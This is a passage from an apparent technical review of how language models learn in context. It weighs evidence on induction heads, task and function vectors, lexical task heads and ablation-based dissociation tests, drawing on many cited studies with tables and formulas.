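| Induction heads and token-loss difference rise together | Correlational | Two layers up to 13 billion parameters |
| Mixing in the previous token's key brings the improvement forward | Causal | One and two layers |
| Ablating induction heads reduces the improvement | Causal | Small models, up to six layers |
| Individual heads also translate or match categories | Examples | 13 billion parameters |

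They had no ablations for their larger models, a gap that later studies have partly filled.

### The single-mechanism hypothesis

Exact copying can't account for most few-shot prompts, because the query is usually new. The fuzzy copying that Olsson and colleagues suspect in large models follows a looser rule:

$$A^*\,B^* \;\ldots\; A \;\rightarrow\; B, \qquad A^* \approx A,\quad B^* \approx B$$

An induction head's match and the continuation it predicts may both be approximate. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* suggests that circuits of this kind perform most in-context learning in large models. If so, recognising a familiar task and learning a new mapping might both consist of finding the right resemblance to earlier text.

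In support, they describe heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test but also perform more abstract tasks. When a sentence is repeated in English, French and German, one head attends to the word that the translation needs next, even where the word order differs. Another works on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category.

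These examples make the hypothesis plausible, but they also show how much the head depends on the rest of the network. Before it can match text about late trains with text about cold soup, earlier layers must represent both as complaints and make sentiment the basis for the match, and the head's final lookup doesn't explain how they do either.

A second difficulty with the approximation $B^* \approx B$ is that the correct answer may not appear in the prompt. If the prompt gives "France -> Paris" and "Japan -> Tokyo" and ends with "Italy ->", the correct answer is "Rome", which no head can copy because it isn't in the text. At best, "Paris" and "Tokyo" indicate what kind of answer to produce, and other components must supply the city.

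The claim is also limited because even a complete explanation of the token-loss difference would leave much of the growth in few-shot learning unexplained. After the abrupt change, this difference was about the same in tiny models and in the one with 13 billion parameters, but in the GPT-3 family the improvement from demonstrations often grew with size. Olsson and colleagues found that larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which a comparison of positions 50 and 500 leaves out.

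### One name for a circuit and a behaviour

Another objection concerns the term "induction head". Olsson and colleagues define it by behaviour, so any head that passes the random-token test qualifies, whatever its mechanism. In earlier work on two-layer models without MLPs, the same team used the term for heads whose weights they had analysed and whose circuit they could describe. They changed the definition because nobody could analyse large models with MLPs in the same way.

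The two definitions, by circuit and by behaviour, agree well in small models without MLPs, where the team could check the scores against the weights. In larger models, the agreement is an assumption. The claim that researchers understand how induction heads work relies on the circuit definition, while the claim that these heads drive in-context learning in large models relies on the behavioural one, so it is a mistake to combine the two claims.

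Different circuits can produce the same copying behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then moves one place forward. The standard circuit needs at least two heads and often has more. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) found three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads in a small transformer, with considerable redundancy. Barez and colleagues write that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although they think the core principle stays the same.

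The simple circuit doesn't fully explain how induction heads work, even in two-layer models. In a comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes replacing the attention of the previous-token head and the induction head with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, exact one-token matching recovered only about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

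A high score is also weak evidence of what a head does on ordinary text. Random tokens have no grammar, meaning or topic, so a head that does more on ordinary text may only copy when tested on them. The translation head has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, while a head that copies literally has a copying score of 0.89. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process the translation head's output further. It is an induction head under their definition, but the name could wrongly suggest that it mainly copies.

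### Learning a map by copying

Copying can also be mistaken for something more sophisticated. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid and gave language models only the sequence of words visited by a random walk across it. At each step, the model had to predict a word next to the current one on the grid.

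Arditi reproduced the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The accuracy at step $t$ is the total probability that the model gives to the neighbours $\mathcal{N}(w_t)$ of the current word:

$$\text{acc}_t = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(w_t)} p(w \mid w_{1:t})$$

Accuracy rose to about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. The model's internal representations also came to resemble the grid. When Arditi averaged the activations for each word and plotted them in two dimensions, words that were neighbours on the grid lay close together. Park and colleagues had interpreted this as a reorganisation that lets the model perform the task, partly because the structure appeared shortly before accuracy rose.

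In Arditi's simpler explanation, every pair of consecutive words in the walk is a pair of neighbours, so if "bird" has followed "apple" once, "bird" is a correct answer whenever "apple" returns. The grid allows only 48 such ordered pairs, so each occurs about 21 times on average in a walk of 1,000 steps. The model can reach full accuracy by confidently recalling just one of a word's neighbours.

To test this, Arditi set the outputs of selected heads to zero:

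| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the walk |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

The grid remained visible in the plot after the removal of 32 induction heads, although accuracy had fallen by more than half. The map-like arrangement is therefore not enough for good performance. Removing 32 previous-token heads did destroy it, which suggests where it comes from. These heads mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, and in a random walk that word is always a neighbour. Arditi gave each word a random vector $e_i$ and mixed in the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

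$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(i)|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} e_j$$

This step alone produced a clear grid in the plot. The apparent map may be a by-product of the first half of the copying circuit.

Copying may not be the whole explanation. Without its top 32 induction heads, the model was still twice as accurate as it would be if it spread probability evenly over the 16 words (about 0.20), and it continued to improve as the walk went on. Weaker induction heads or another mechanism could account for the rest. Arditi also notes that simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

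Copying also dominates on some more complex sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic hierarchical sequences. A model with three billion parameters did much worse than before, but still better than chance. In these experiments and on the grid, the next token has usually occurred earlier in the text, as copying requires.

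### Training models to copy less

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the answer is not in the prompt. The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they left out the loss on every token that completed a repeated sequence of two or more tokens, about 32% of the total. The repetitions stayed in that model's input, but it was not directly trained to predict them.

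Its accuracy at repeating random tokens ended up 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. In a control run by Sahin and colleagues, leaving out the same number of tokens at random did not have this effect.

The model still learned to answer from demonstrations when it had to produce something new, such as the capital of a country or the translation of a word. This ability emerged at about the same time as in the ordinary model. Sahin and colleagues compared the two models on 34 such tasks. The model that copied less did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. When no demonstration contained the correct answer, it did better on 26 of 28. Part of the ordinary model's success had come from copying answers that happened to be in the prompt.

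This model did not change abruptly during training, and its token-loss difference got worse over time. Sahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only tokens that copying could not predict. The ordinary model showed no sudden improvement on these tokens either, and the two models did not differ significantly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to reflect copying rather than in-context learning in general.

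These results are strong evidence against the idea that other kinds of in-context learning grow out of exact copying. They are less decisive about the looser rule, because the intervention weakened copying without eliminating it and targeted only literal repetition. Heads that match one complaint with another could still have developed. A stricter version also left out the loss on near-identical tokens, such as the same word with and without a space before it. A model trained this way did better than the ordinary one on only 7 of 24 tasks, but on 16 of 26 when the demonstrations never contained the answer. Sahin and colleagues caution that the stricter version also removes useful training signal unrelated to copying.

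## Moving activations between prompts: task vectors and function vectors

The model that Sahin and colleagues trained to copy less could still name a capital city that appeared nowhere in its prompt, so it must have taken something from the demonstrations other than a token to repeat. If this was a compact summary of the task, moving it into a prompt without demonstrations should let the model perform the task there. Two teams reported in 2023 that this works.

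### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, suggest that a model handles a few-shot prompt in two steps. It condenses the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta$ and then applies $\theta$ to the query $x$:

$$T([S,x]) \approx f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

$T$ is the whole model, $\mathcal{A}$ stands for the work of its first $L$ layers, and $f$ for the work of the rest. The formula is restrictive because the demonstrations can affect the answer only through $\theta$. To test it on antonyms, the experimenter

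1. runs the model on demonstrations such as "hot -> cold" and "up -> down", followed by a dummy query such as "tall ->",
2. saves the hidden state at the last arrow after layer $L$, which is the task vector,
3. runs the model on "big ->" without demonstrations, but overwrites the hidden state at the arrow in the same layer with the saved one, and
4. lets the remaining layers finish and checks whether the model answers "small".

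The dummy query keeps the answer out of the vector, since a state saved from a prompt ending in "big ->" might already contain "small". The second prompt omits the demonstrations so that the later layers can't attend to them.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and picked the best layer for each model on separate data. On average, the vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with demonstrations. With neither demonstrations nor a vector, they reached only 10% to 20%. Individual tasks varied a great deal:

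| Model | Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| LLaMA 13B | Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Lower to upper case | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B | English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |

Vectors from different demonstrations of the same task lay closer together than vectors from different tasks, as expected if they represent the task rather than the particular examples. Some were also partly readable. When Hendel and colleagues converted LLaMA 13B's vector for translating French into English to its nearest words, the list included "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt. Pythia 12B's vector for the same task yielded only common words and single letters.

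### Function vectors

A task vector contains everything at one position in one layer, so it doesn't reveal which components produced it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the signal to individual attention heads. For a task $t$ such as antonyms, their procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on many antonym prompts that it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, this average is $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
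2. Make corrupted prompts $\tilde{p}$ by shuffling the labels, so that "hot" might be paired with "down".
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much more probable the correct answer $y$ becomes. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f\big(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

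4. Average the effect over prompts and over all tasks, and keep the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the highest scores.
5. Add up the average outputs of these heads for the task in question:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

If replacing one head's output raises the probability of "small" from 10% to 14%, its score on that prompt is 0.04. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads. They used the same 10 heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. They added the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, whereas a task vector replaces the existing activation.

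The results on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses, were as follows:

| Model | Query alone | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so GPT-J's 57.5% means that the vector restored a little over half of those correct answers. The vector did much better when the prompt also included shuffled demonstrations. These still show the format and the kind of word to produce, which suggests that the vector doesn't supply all of this information itself.

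The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it.

If adding the vector $v$ to "happy" gave "sad" and adding it to "sad" gave "happy", then adding it twice would change nothing and $v$ would have to be zero. The vector therefore can't be a simple shift in meaning that turns one word into another. The later layers must find the antonym, and the vector specifies that task. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that the effect dropped sharply when they inserted the vector in a late layer, where little processing remains.

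### Sufficiency and normal use

A successful transplant shows that the vector is sufficient for the task, but not that the network normally works this way. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the later layers can also attend to the demonstrations, where a copying head might find the answer. The test prompt is designed to rule this out.

Hendel and colleagues therefore ran a test with demonstrations in place. The prompt demonstrated one task, and the inserted vector came from another.

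| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the inserted vector | Answers that fit the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 95% |
| Last item of a list | First item | 78% |
| Next letter | Upper case | 77% |

They conclude that the model relies mainly on the vector and makes little use of the demonstrations. The list result is weaker evidence than the others, because the LLaMA models gave the first item in 77% to 96% of cases even without demonstrations. Overwriting the state at the arrow also erases whatever other mechanisms had contributed there by that layer, so only later layers can counteract the vector. The test does suggest that those layers don't draw on the demonstrations enough to override it.

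Many experimenters also amplify the vector. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tried multiples of up to five and reported the best result. A signal that strong might affect later components in a way that no ordinary prompt does. Researchers have to remove the signal from an ordinary run to find out whether a model depends on it. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does.

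It is also unclear how much a vector adds to what the model can already do. Nadaf built vectors for 12 tasks in six models with seven to nine billion parameters and tested each vector on eight wordings of its task. For the tasks that worked best on Llama-3.1-8B, switching to another wording reduced performance by less than 10 points. But every wording names the task, as in "The opposite of happy is", so the model didn't have to rely on the vector alone to identify it. The vectors' success also correlated with the model's accuracy without demonstrations, at between 0.72 and 0.87. Nadaf concludes that vectors redirect existing capabilities rather than add new ones.

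That conclusion also fits the tasks in the original studies. Models learn antonyms, capitals and translations in pretraining, so the vector only has to select a familiar task. These transplants are good evidence of an internal signal for task recognition. They provide much less evidence about whether a vector can hold a mapping that the model first encountered in the prompt, such as "foo" for a pleasant evening.

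### How the heads combine

If a function vector summarises the demonstrations, each one should contribute something to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured these contributions, mainly in Gemma 2-2B. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only the query and one demonstration, and recorded the function vector $v_i$ that resulted. The vector for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum:

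$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

They fitted a single set of weights $w_i$ across many prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the list. The average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the real vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Inserting the sum into a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the real vector's effect.

This resembles a process that adds up evidence from each demonstration, but the heads give some demonstrations more weight than others. In a capitalisation task, an example whose input is already in capitals fits plain copying just as well. Wang and colleagues made prompts with two such ambiguous examples for every clear one, and the function-vector heads attended more to the clear examples. This preference grew when the model could compare demonstrations with one another. The model therefore does part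 of the task identification before these heads collect their signal.

Some of the heads that respond to the task push against the correct answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, for example A if the sum exceeds 7. Wang looked for heads whose contribution depended on the labels in the demonstrations, and scored each head $h$ by

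$$d_h = \text{mean}\left(\frac{R_h^{\text{direct}} - R^{\text{corr}}}{R^{\text{clean}} - R^{\text{corr}}}\right)$$

$R$ is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. "Clean" refers to the original prompt, "corr" to one that demonstrates a different rule, and "direct" to a run that changes only the head's direct contribution to the answer. A score of 0.05 means the head alone accounts for 5% of the difference between the two prompts. Heads at or above 0.05 are "writers", and heads at or below −0.05 are "cancellers".

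Across the six combinations of model and rule family, there were 54 writer roles and 27 canceller roles. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while removing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the writers lowered $R$ by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both barely changed it. An experimenter who only removed both groups together might have concluded that these heads play no part in the task.

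The models were poor at these tasks. The smallest got 54.6% right on the same family of rules, where guessing gives 50%, so the opposition might be weaker in models that have mastered the rule. The heads' roles can also change with the task, as one group of cancellers on a rule task supported correct answers on an antonym task. Todd and colleagues' procedure keeps only the heads with the highest average scores, so it leaves out heads that consistently oppose the answer. A function vector is therefore built from selected helpful signals and may contain less opposing signal than what the model normally computes.

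### What the vector needs downstream

A vector that specifies a task for later layers is useful only if the model has components that can perform that task. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this on two rules for sequences of three unrelated words. The third word repeats the first under the ABA rule, as in "lamp, river, lamp", and the second under the ABB rule.

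Earlier research had found a three-stage circuit for this task. Abstraction heads turn words into variables, so that "lamp" becomes A. Symbolic induction heads predict the next variable from the pattern in the demonstrations. Retrieval heads then fetch the word that the variable stands for.

Wessel extracted a function vector for each rule from Gemma 2-2B, multiplied it by 25, and added it to prompts that contained only the first two words. In further runs, Wessel also set one stage's outputs to zero.

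| Condition | ABA rule | ABB rule |
|---|---|---|
| First two words alone | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, 7 symbolic induction heads off | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, 9 retrieval heads off | 13% | 29% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.5%, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the gain. The vector could replace the symbolic induction heads completely on ABB and partly on ABA. It could not replace the retrieval heads, because it specifies which word to fetch but doesn't contain the word.

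In this circuit, the vector representing the task first selects the rule, and the retrieval heads then copy the right word. This counts against treating task representation and copying as rival explanations, at least for tasks whose answer is in the prompt.

The circuit also seems to exist before the demonstrations have much effect. Wessel could identify its main heads with a single demonstration in the prompt, when Gemma 2-2B followed the ABA rule only 17% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88% when Wessel copied the three stages' activations from a prompt with ten demonstrations into the one-demonstration prompt. Wessel infers that demonstrations strengthen the input to a circuit already formed in training. The model may therefore use a procedure it already has even when the prompt's words are arbitrary, which makes it harder to distinguish recognising a task from learning one. The ABA rule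 is very simple, though, and many mappings that people can put in a prompt have no ready-made circuit.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports that function vectors matter more when a model must retrieve knowledge from pretraining than when it must understand information in the prompt. The study found them mainly in self-attention layers and in the layers of Mamba, a state space architecture. It suggests that Mamba's successor, Mamba2, may use a different mechanism. Models with similar scores may therefore learn from demonstrations in different ways.

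### Mappings that one vector can't hold

The claim in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a single vector is too narrow for many mappings rests on a proof about simplified transformers without softmax. These models estimate the mapping from the demonstrations as a matrix, roughly $W' = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. The study proposes that a task vector acts like one blended demonstration, with input $x_{\text{tv}}$ and output $y_{\text{tv}}$. The estimate then shrinks to

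$$W' = y_{\text{tv}}\, x_{\text{tv}}^\top$$

Such a matrix has rank one, which means that every output is a multiple of the same vector, $y_{\text{tv}}$.

This rules out most tasks that work in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". For any such pair, the matrix must satisfy $y = W'x$ and $x = W'y$. Both $x$ and $y$ are therefore multiples of $y_{\text{tv}}$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Substituting gives $x = W'y = cW'x = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, which means the matrix can only swap vectors that are identical or exact opposites.

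To see whether real models have the same limit, the researchers mixed both directions of a task in prompts for Llama-7B:

| Mixed task | Ten demonstrations | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100% | 55% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |

The case task is the clearest failure, because the model did it perfectly with demonstrations and the vector reached at least 91% accuracy on each direction alone. The translation result is harder to interpret because the model also did poorly with the full prompt.

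Copying and antonyms are the exceptions the proof predicts, if antonyms have roughly opposite vectors. But antonyms may work for a simpler reason. "Give the opposite" is one familiar task, whereas switching case in both directions may be two tasks for the model, and a vector that blends them doesn't specify which to apply to a given letter. Either way, a single vector loses information that the demonstrations contained and the intact model used. Inserting a separate vector at every arrow helped only a little, raising Llama-13B's accuracy on mixed tasks with four demonstrations to 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for one vector.

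A fixed vector has another weakness, which is that it adds the same thing whatever the query. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, worked out what demonstrations do to an attention head. Let $u'$ be the head's output if it could not see the demonstrations, and $w$ the share of its attention that goes to everything else. The output with demonstrations is exactly

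$$u = w\,u' + b, \qquad b = \sum_{i \in \text{demonstrations}} \alpha_i v_i$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the attention to position $i$ and $v_i$ the value there. If the demonstrations take 70% of the attention, the head retains only 30% of its usual output and adds what it has read from them. A function vector imitates the addition but omits the scaling, and because $u'$ depends on the query, so does the effect of the scaling.

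Xiong and colleagues average $w$ and $b$ over a set of examples and apply them to new queries without demonstrations. On four models with three to eight billion parameters, this "task operator" did best overall among the methods they compared, which included task vectors and function vectors. A task vector recovered much of the benefit of demonstrations on simple tasks such as converting text to upper case, but the older methods failed on problems that need several steps of reasoning.

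The evidence for a task representation is that averages from some queries work on others. The equation alone isn't evidence, because it would hold for any text placed before a query. But the full operator covers every layer and many token positions, and the layers and positions that matter most vary by task. For harder tasks, what the model extracts from its demonstrations may therefore be spread too widely to count as one compact summary.

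### Examples and instructions

People can also specify a task by describing it. If the model has a general representation of "give the antonym", an instruction and a list of examples should both produce it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted Todd and colleagues' procedure to instructions. They replaced the shuffled labels with uninformative text, such as an instruction for another task. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

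The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions had only 7 heads in common in the models with three billion parameters and 4 in those with eight billion. That is still more than chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would share 0.4 heads on average.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which might mean that they contain different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the gain comes from a stronger signal. Davidson and colleagues also used the heads chosen for one kind of prompt to build vectors from the other kind. Heads chosen for instructions usually worked better with demonstrations than heads chosen for demonstrations did with instructions. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt use different mechanisms that partly overlap,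 but add that their method might miss a common representation.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap by looking for a different class of heads. They converted each head's output to its nearest words and looked for heads whose words describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of these "lexical task heads" gives "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. Separate retrieval heads produce answers such as "Tokyo". On average over 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared between prompts with examples and prompts with instructions.

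The two results are compatible because the studies selected heads by different criteria:

| | Function-vector heads | Lexical task heads |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for selection | Raises the probability of the correct answer | Output resembles words for the task |
| Scope | Top 20 on average over all tasks | Any number, chosen for each task |
| Shared by examples and instructions | 4 to 7 of 20 | 73% on average |

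A head can help greatly even if its output resembles no word, and heads whose output matches words for the task can fall outside the 20 most influential. Nadaf found vectors that worked more than 90% of the time although their nearest words were incoherent. The standard for lexical heads is also lenient, since a head needs only one matching word among the top ten in 10% of prompts.

The order of processing may explain the rest. The model has to infer the task from examples, whereas an instruction states it, so different heads could handle each early on and then activate the same description of the task. Yang and colleagues also expect the model to first detect the task differently from examples than from instructions. Davidson and colleagues' data fit this explanation, because the shared function-vector heads tended to be in later layers, where the outputs for the two kinds of prompt were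 also more alike.

Causal tests support a role for the shared description. Inserting the lexical heads' activations into bare queries recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. A misleading example can activate the wrong description. Yang and colleagues gave the model "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" and asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". The example of Hwasong-6, a missile, fits "country of origin" as well as "maker", and it strengthened the heads for the competing task.

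If this account is right, learning from demonstrations and following instructions begin differently but share later stages. Researchers would then see two abilities if they studied the early heads, but largely one if they studied the later heads.

### Task schema and binding

In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim (2025) argues that learning from demonstrations has two separate parts. A task schema is the type of task, such as matching names with sports, and a binding is a particular pair, such as Tim with basketball. Kim tested nine models with 370 million to 13 billion parameters, including one Mamba model, and reports a double dissociation, based on transfer rates between prompts of 100% for schemas and 62% for bindings.

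For the schema, Kim took the output of a late MLP from a prompt that matched names with foods, put it into one that matched names with sports, and measured the total probability of 50 food words. In eight transformers, an MLP output from a prompt of the same type preserved on average 113.8% of the effect of demonstrations, while one from a prompt of a different type preserved 0.9%. The figure can exceed 100% because the inserted signal may be stronger than the original.

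To test whether the binding transferred, Kim used one prompt that paired Tim with basketball and another that paired him with tennis. Kim then replaced the whole residual stream at the query in the tennis prompt with the one from the basketball prompt. The transfer succeeded if "basketball" became the model's top answer.

A double dissociation requires evidence in all four cells of a table like this:

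| Intervention | Effect on the type of task | Effect on the particular pair |
|---|---|---|
| Late MLP output | 100% transfer | should be absent |
| Residual stream | should be absent | 62% transfer |

The two rates measure each intervention on only one kind of information, so they would be just as high if both interventions moved both kinds. One of the missing measurements is unlikely ever to give the required result. The residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier MLPs, so replacing it should transfer the type of task along with the pair.

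The gap between 100% and 62% also doesn't show that the mechanisms differ. Any shift towards 50 words counts as a success in the schema test, while the binding test requires one exact word. The binding test is therefore harder to pass, and a single mechanism could produce both rates.

What each intervention moved is also uncertain. In OPT-1.3B, Kim replaced the residual stream after layer 22 of 24. By then it may already contain the answer "basketball", so the intervention may have moved the answer rather than the association that led to it. Similarly, a late MLP that merely makes food words more likely would pass the schema test, which would be label-space recognition without any knowledge of how names relate to foods.

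Kim's results show that information about the kind of answer is concentrated in late MLPs and can be transferred between prompts. To establish that there are two separable mechanisms, an experimenter would have to show that disabling one component makes the model lose the type of task but keep the pairs, and that disabling another does the reverse, using the same measures in both cases.

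## Removing attention heads: what few-shot performance depends on

Kim's comparison lacked two of the four measurements that a double dissociation requires. Ablation can provide all four, because researchers can damage one model in several ways and run the same tests on each damaged version. Researchers borrowed this reasoning from neuropsychology, where the damage comes from brain injuries.

### Single and double dissociations

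Suppose that removing some heads lowers a model's accuracy with abstract labels from 80% to 55% but leaves its accuracy with random labels at 70%. This single dissociation is weak evidence for two systems, because learning an abstract mapping may be harder, and any damage tends to affect harder tasks first.

In a double dissociation, removing other heads has the opposite effect, lowering accuracy with random labels but not with abstract ones. Difficulty can't explain both results, because each task would have to be harder than the other. Researchers have used such patterns to argue, for example, that the brain has separate mechanisms for regular past tenses such as "walked" and irregular ones such as "went". *Commentary on Thomas* points to computer models that offer another explanation, in which a single integrated system handles both.

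Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that one process can mimic a double dissociation as well as a single one. Graded damage is the simplest way for this to happen. In this invented example, both tasks depend on the same resource:

| Damage to the resource | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Light | 60% | 90% |
| Heavy | 55% | 20% |

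A patient with light damage does much better on task 2 than on task 1, and a patient with heavy damage does the reverse. Someone who saw only these two patients might infer that the tasks depend on two separate systems, although the patients differ only in how much of one resource they have lost.

A stricter test would require each kind of damage to leave the other task intact. That excludes this case, but not a single process that helps one task at the expense of the other. In the one-process formula for labels, damage that made the model give less weight to each demonstration would hurt answers with abstract labels and spare those with random ones. Damage that made it give more weight would do the reverse. Dunn and Kirsner therefore look for a stronger pattern called reversed association, in which two scores rise and fall together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across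 others. A single process can't produce both if strengthening it always helps or always hurts a given task.

Damage in different places can impair different abilities even when a network has no separate module for each. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, simulated the reading of abstract and concrete words with one such network. Damage to one set of connections mostly impaired abstract words, while damage to another mostly impaired concrete ones. Random damage to the same connections could also produce either impairment, so comparing only one pair of damaged networks could be misleading.

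Dissociations can still rule out explanations. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater notes that even a single dissociation is a powerful constraint if whole classes of models can't reproduce it. For in-context learning, the most obvious explanation to test is that it comes mostly from copying by induction heads.

### Removing induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In Llama-3-8B, this is about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

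Some of their tasks used the labels "foo" and "bar" for patterns that models would rarely have met in training. In one, "X H X H" is "foo" because two letters repeat, while four random letters are "bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "bar". With ten demonstrations, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy was as follows:

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
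|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing induction heads clearly reduced the benefit of demonstrations more than removing random heads did. On familiar tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over none. When the task was telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads cut this improvement by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random.

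In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads but blocked part of their attention, so that a token could not attend to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier in the prompt. For example, a fruit could not attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. Accuracy usually fell about as much as when they removed the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it fell further. They conclude that the heads rely on a fuzzy version of matching and copying.

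This experiment doesn't distinguish copying from building a task summary. On the letter tasks, the block covered labels, colons and line breaks, so a head that collected labels for a summary would also have lost its input. Blocking a head's attention to these tokens may do more harm than removing the head, because softmax moves the attention to other tokens and the head may then write misleading information into the residual stream.

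### Separating two overlapping sets of heads

A head that copies random tokens well may also contribute to a function vector, and removing such a head disables both functions. Yin and Steinhardt looked for this overlap in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

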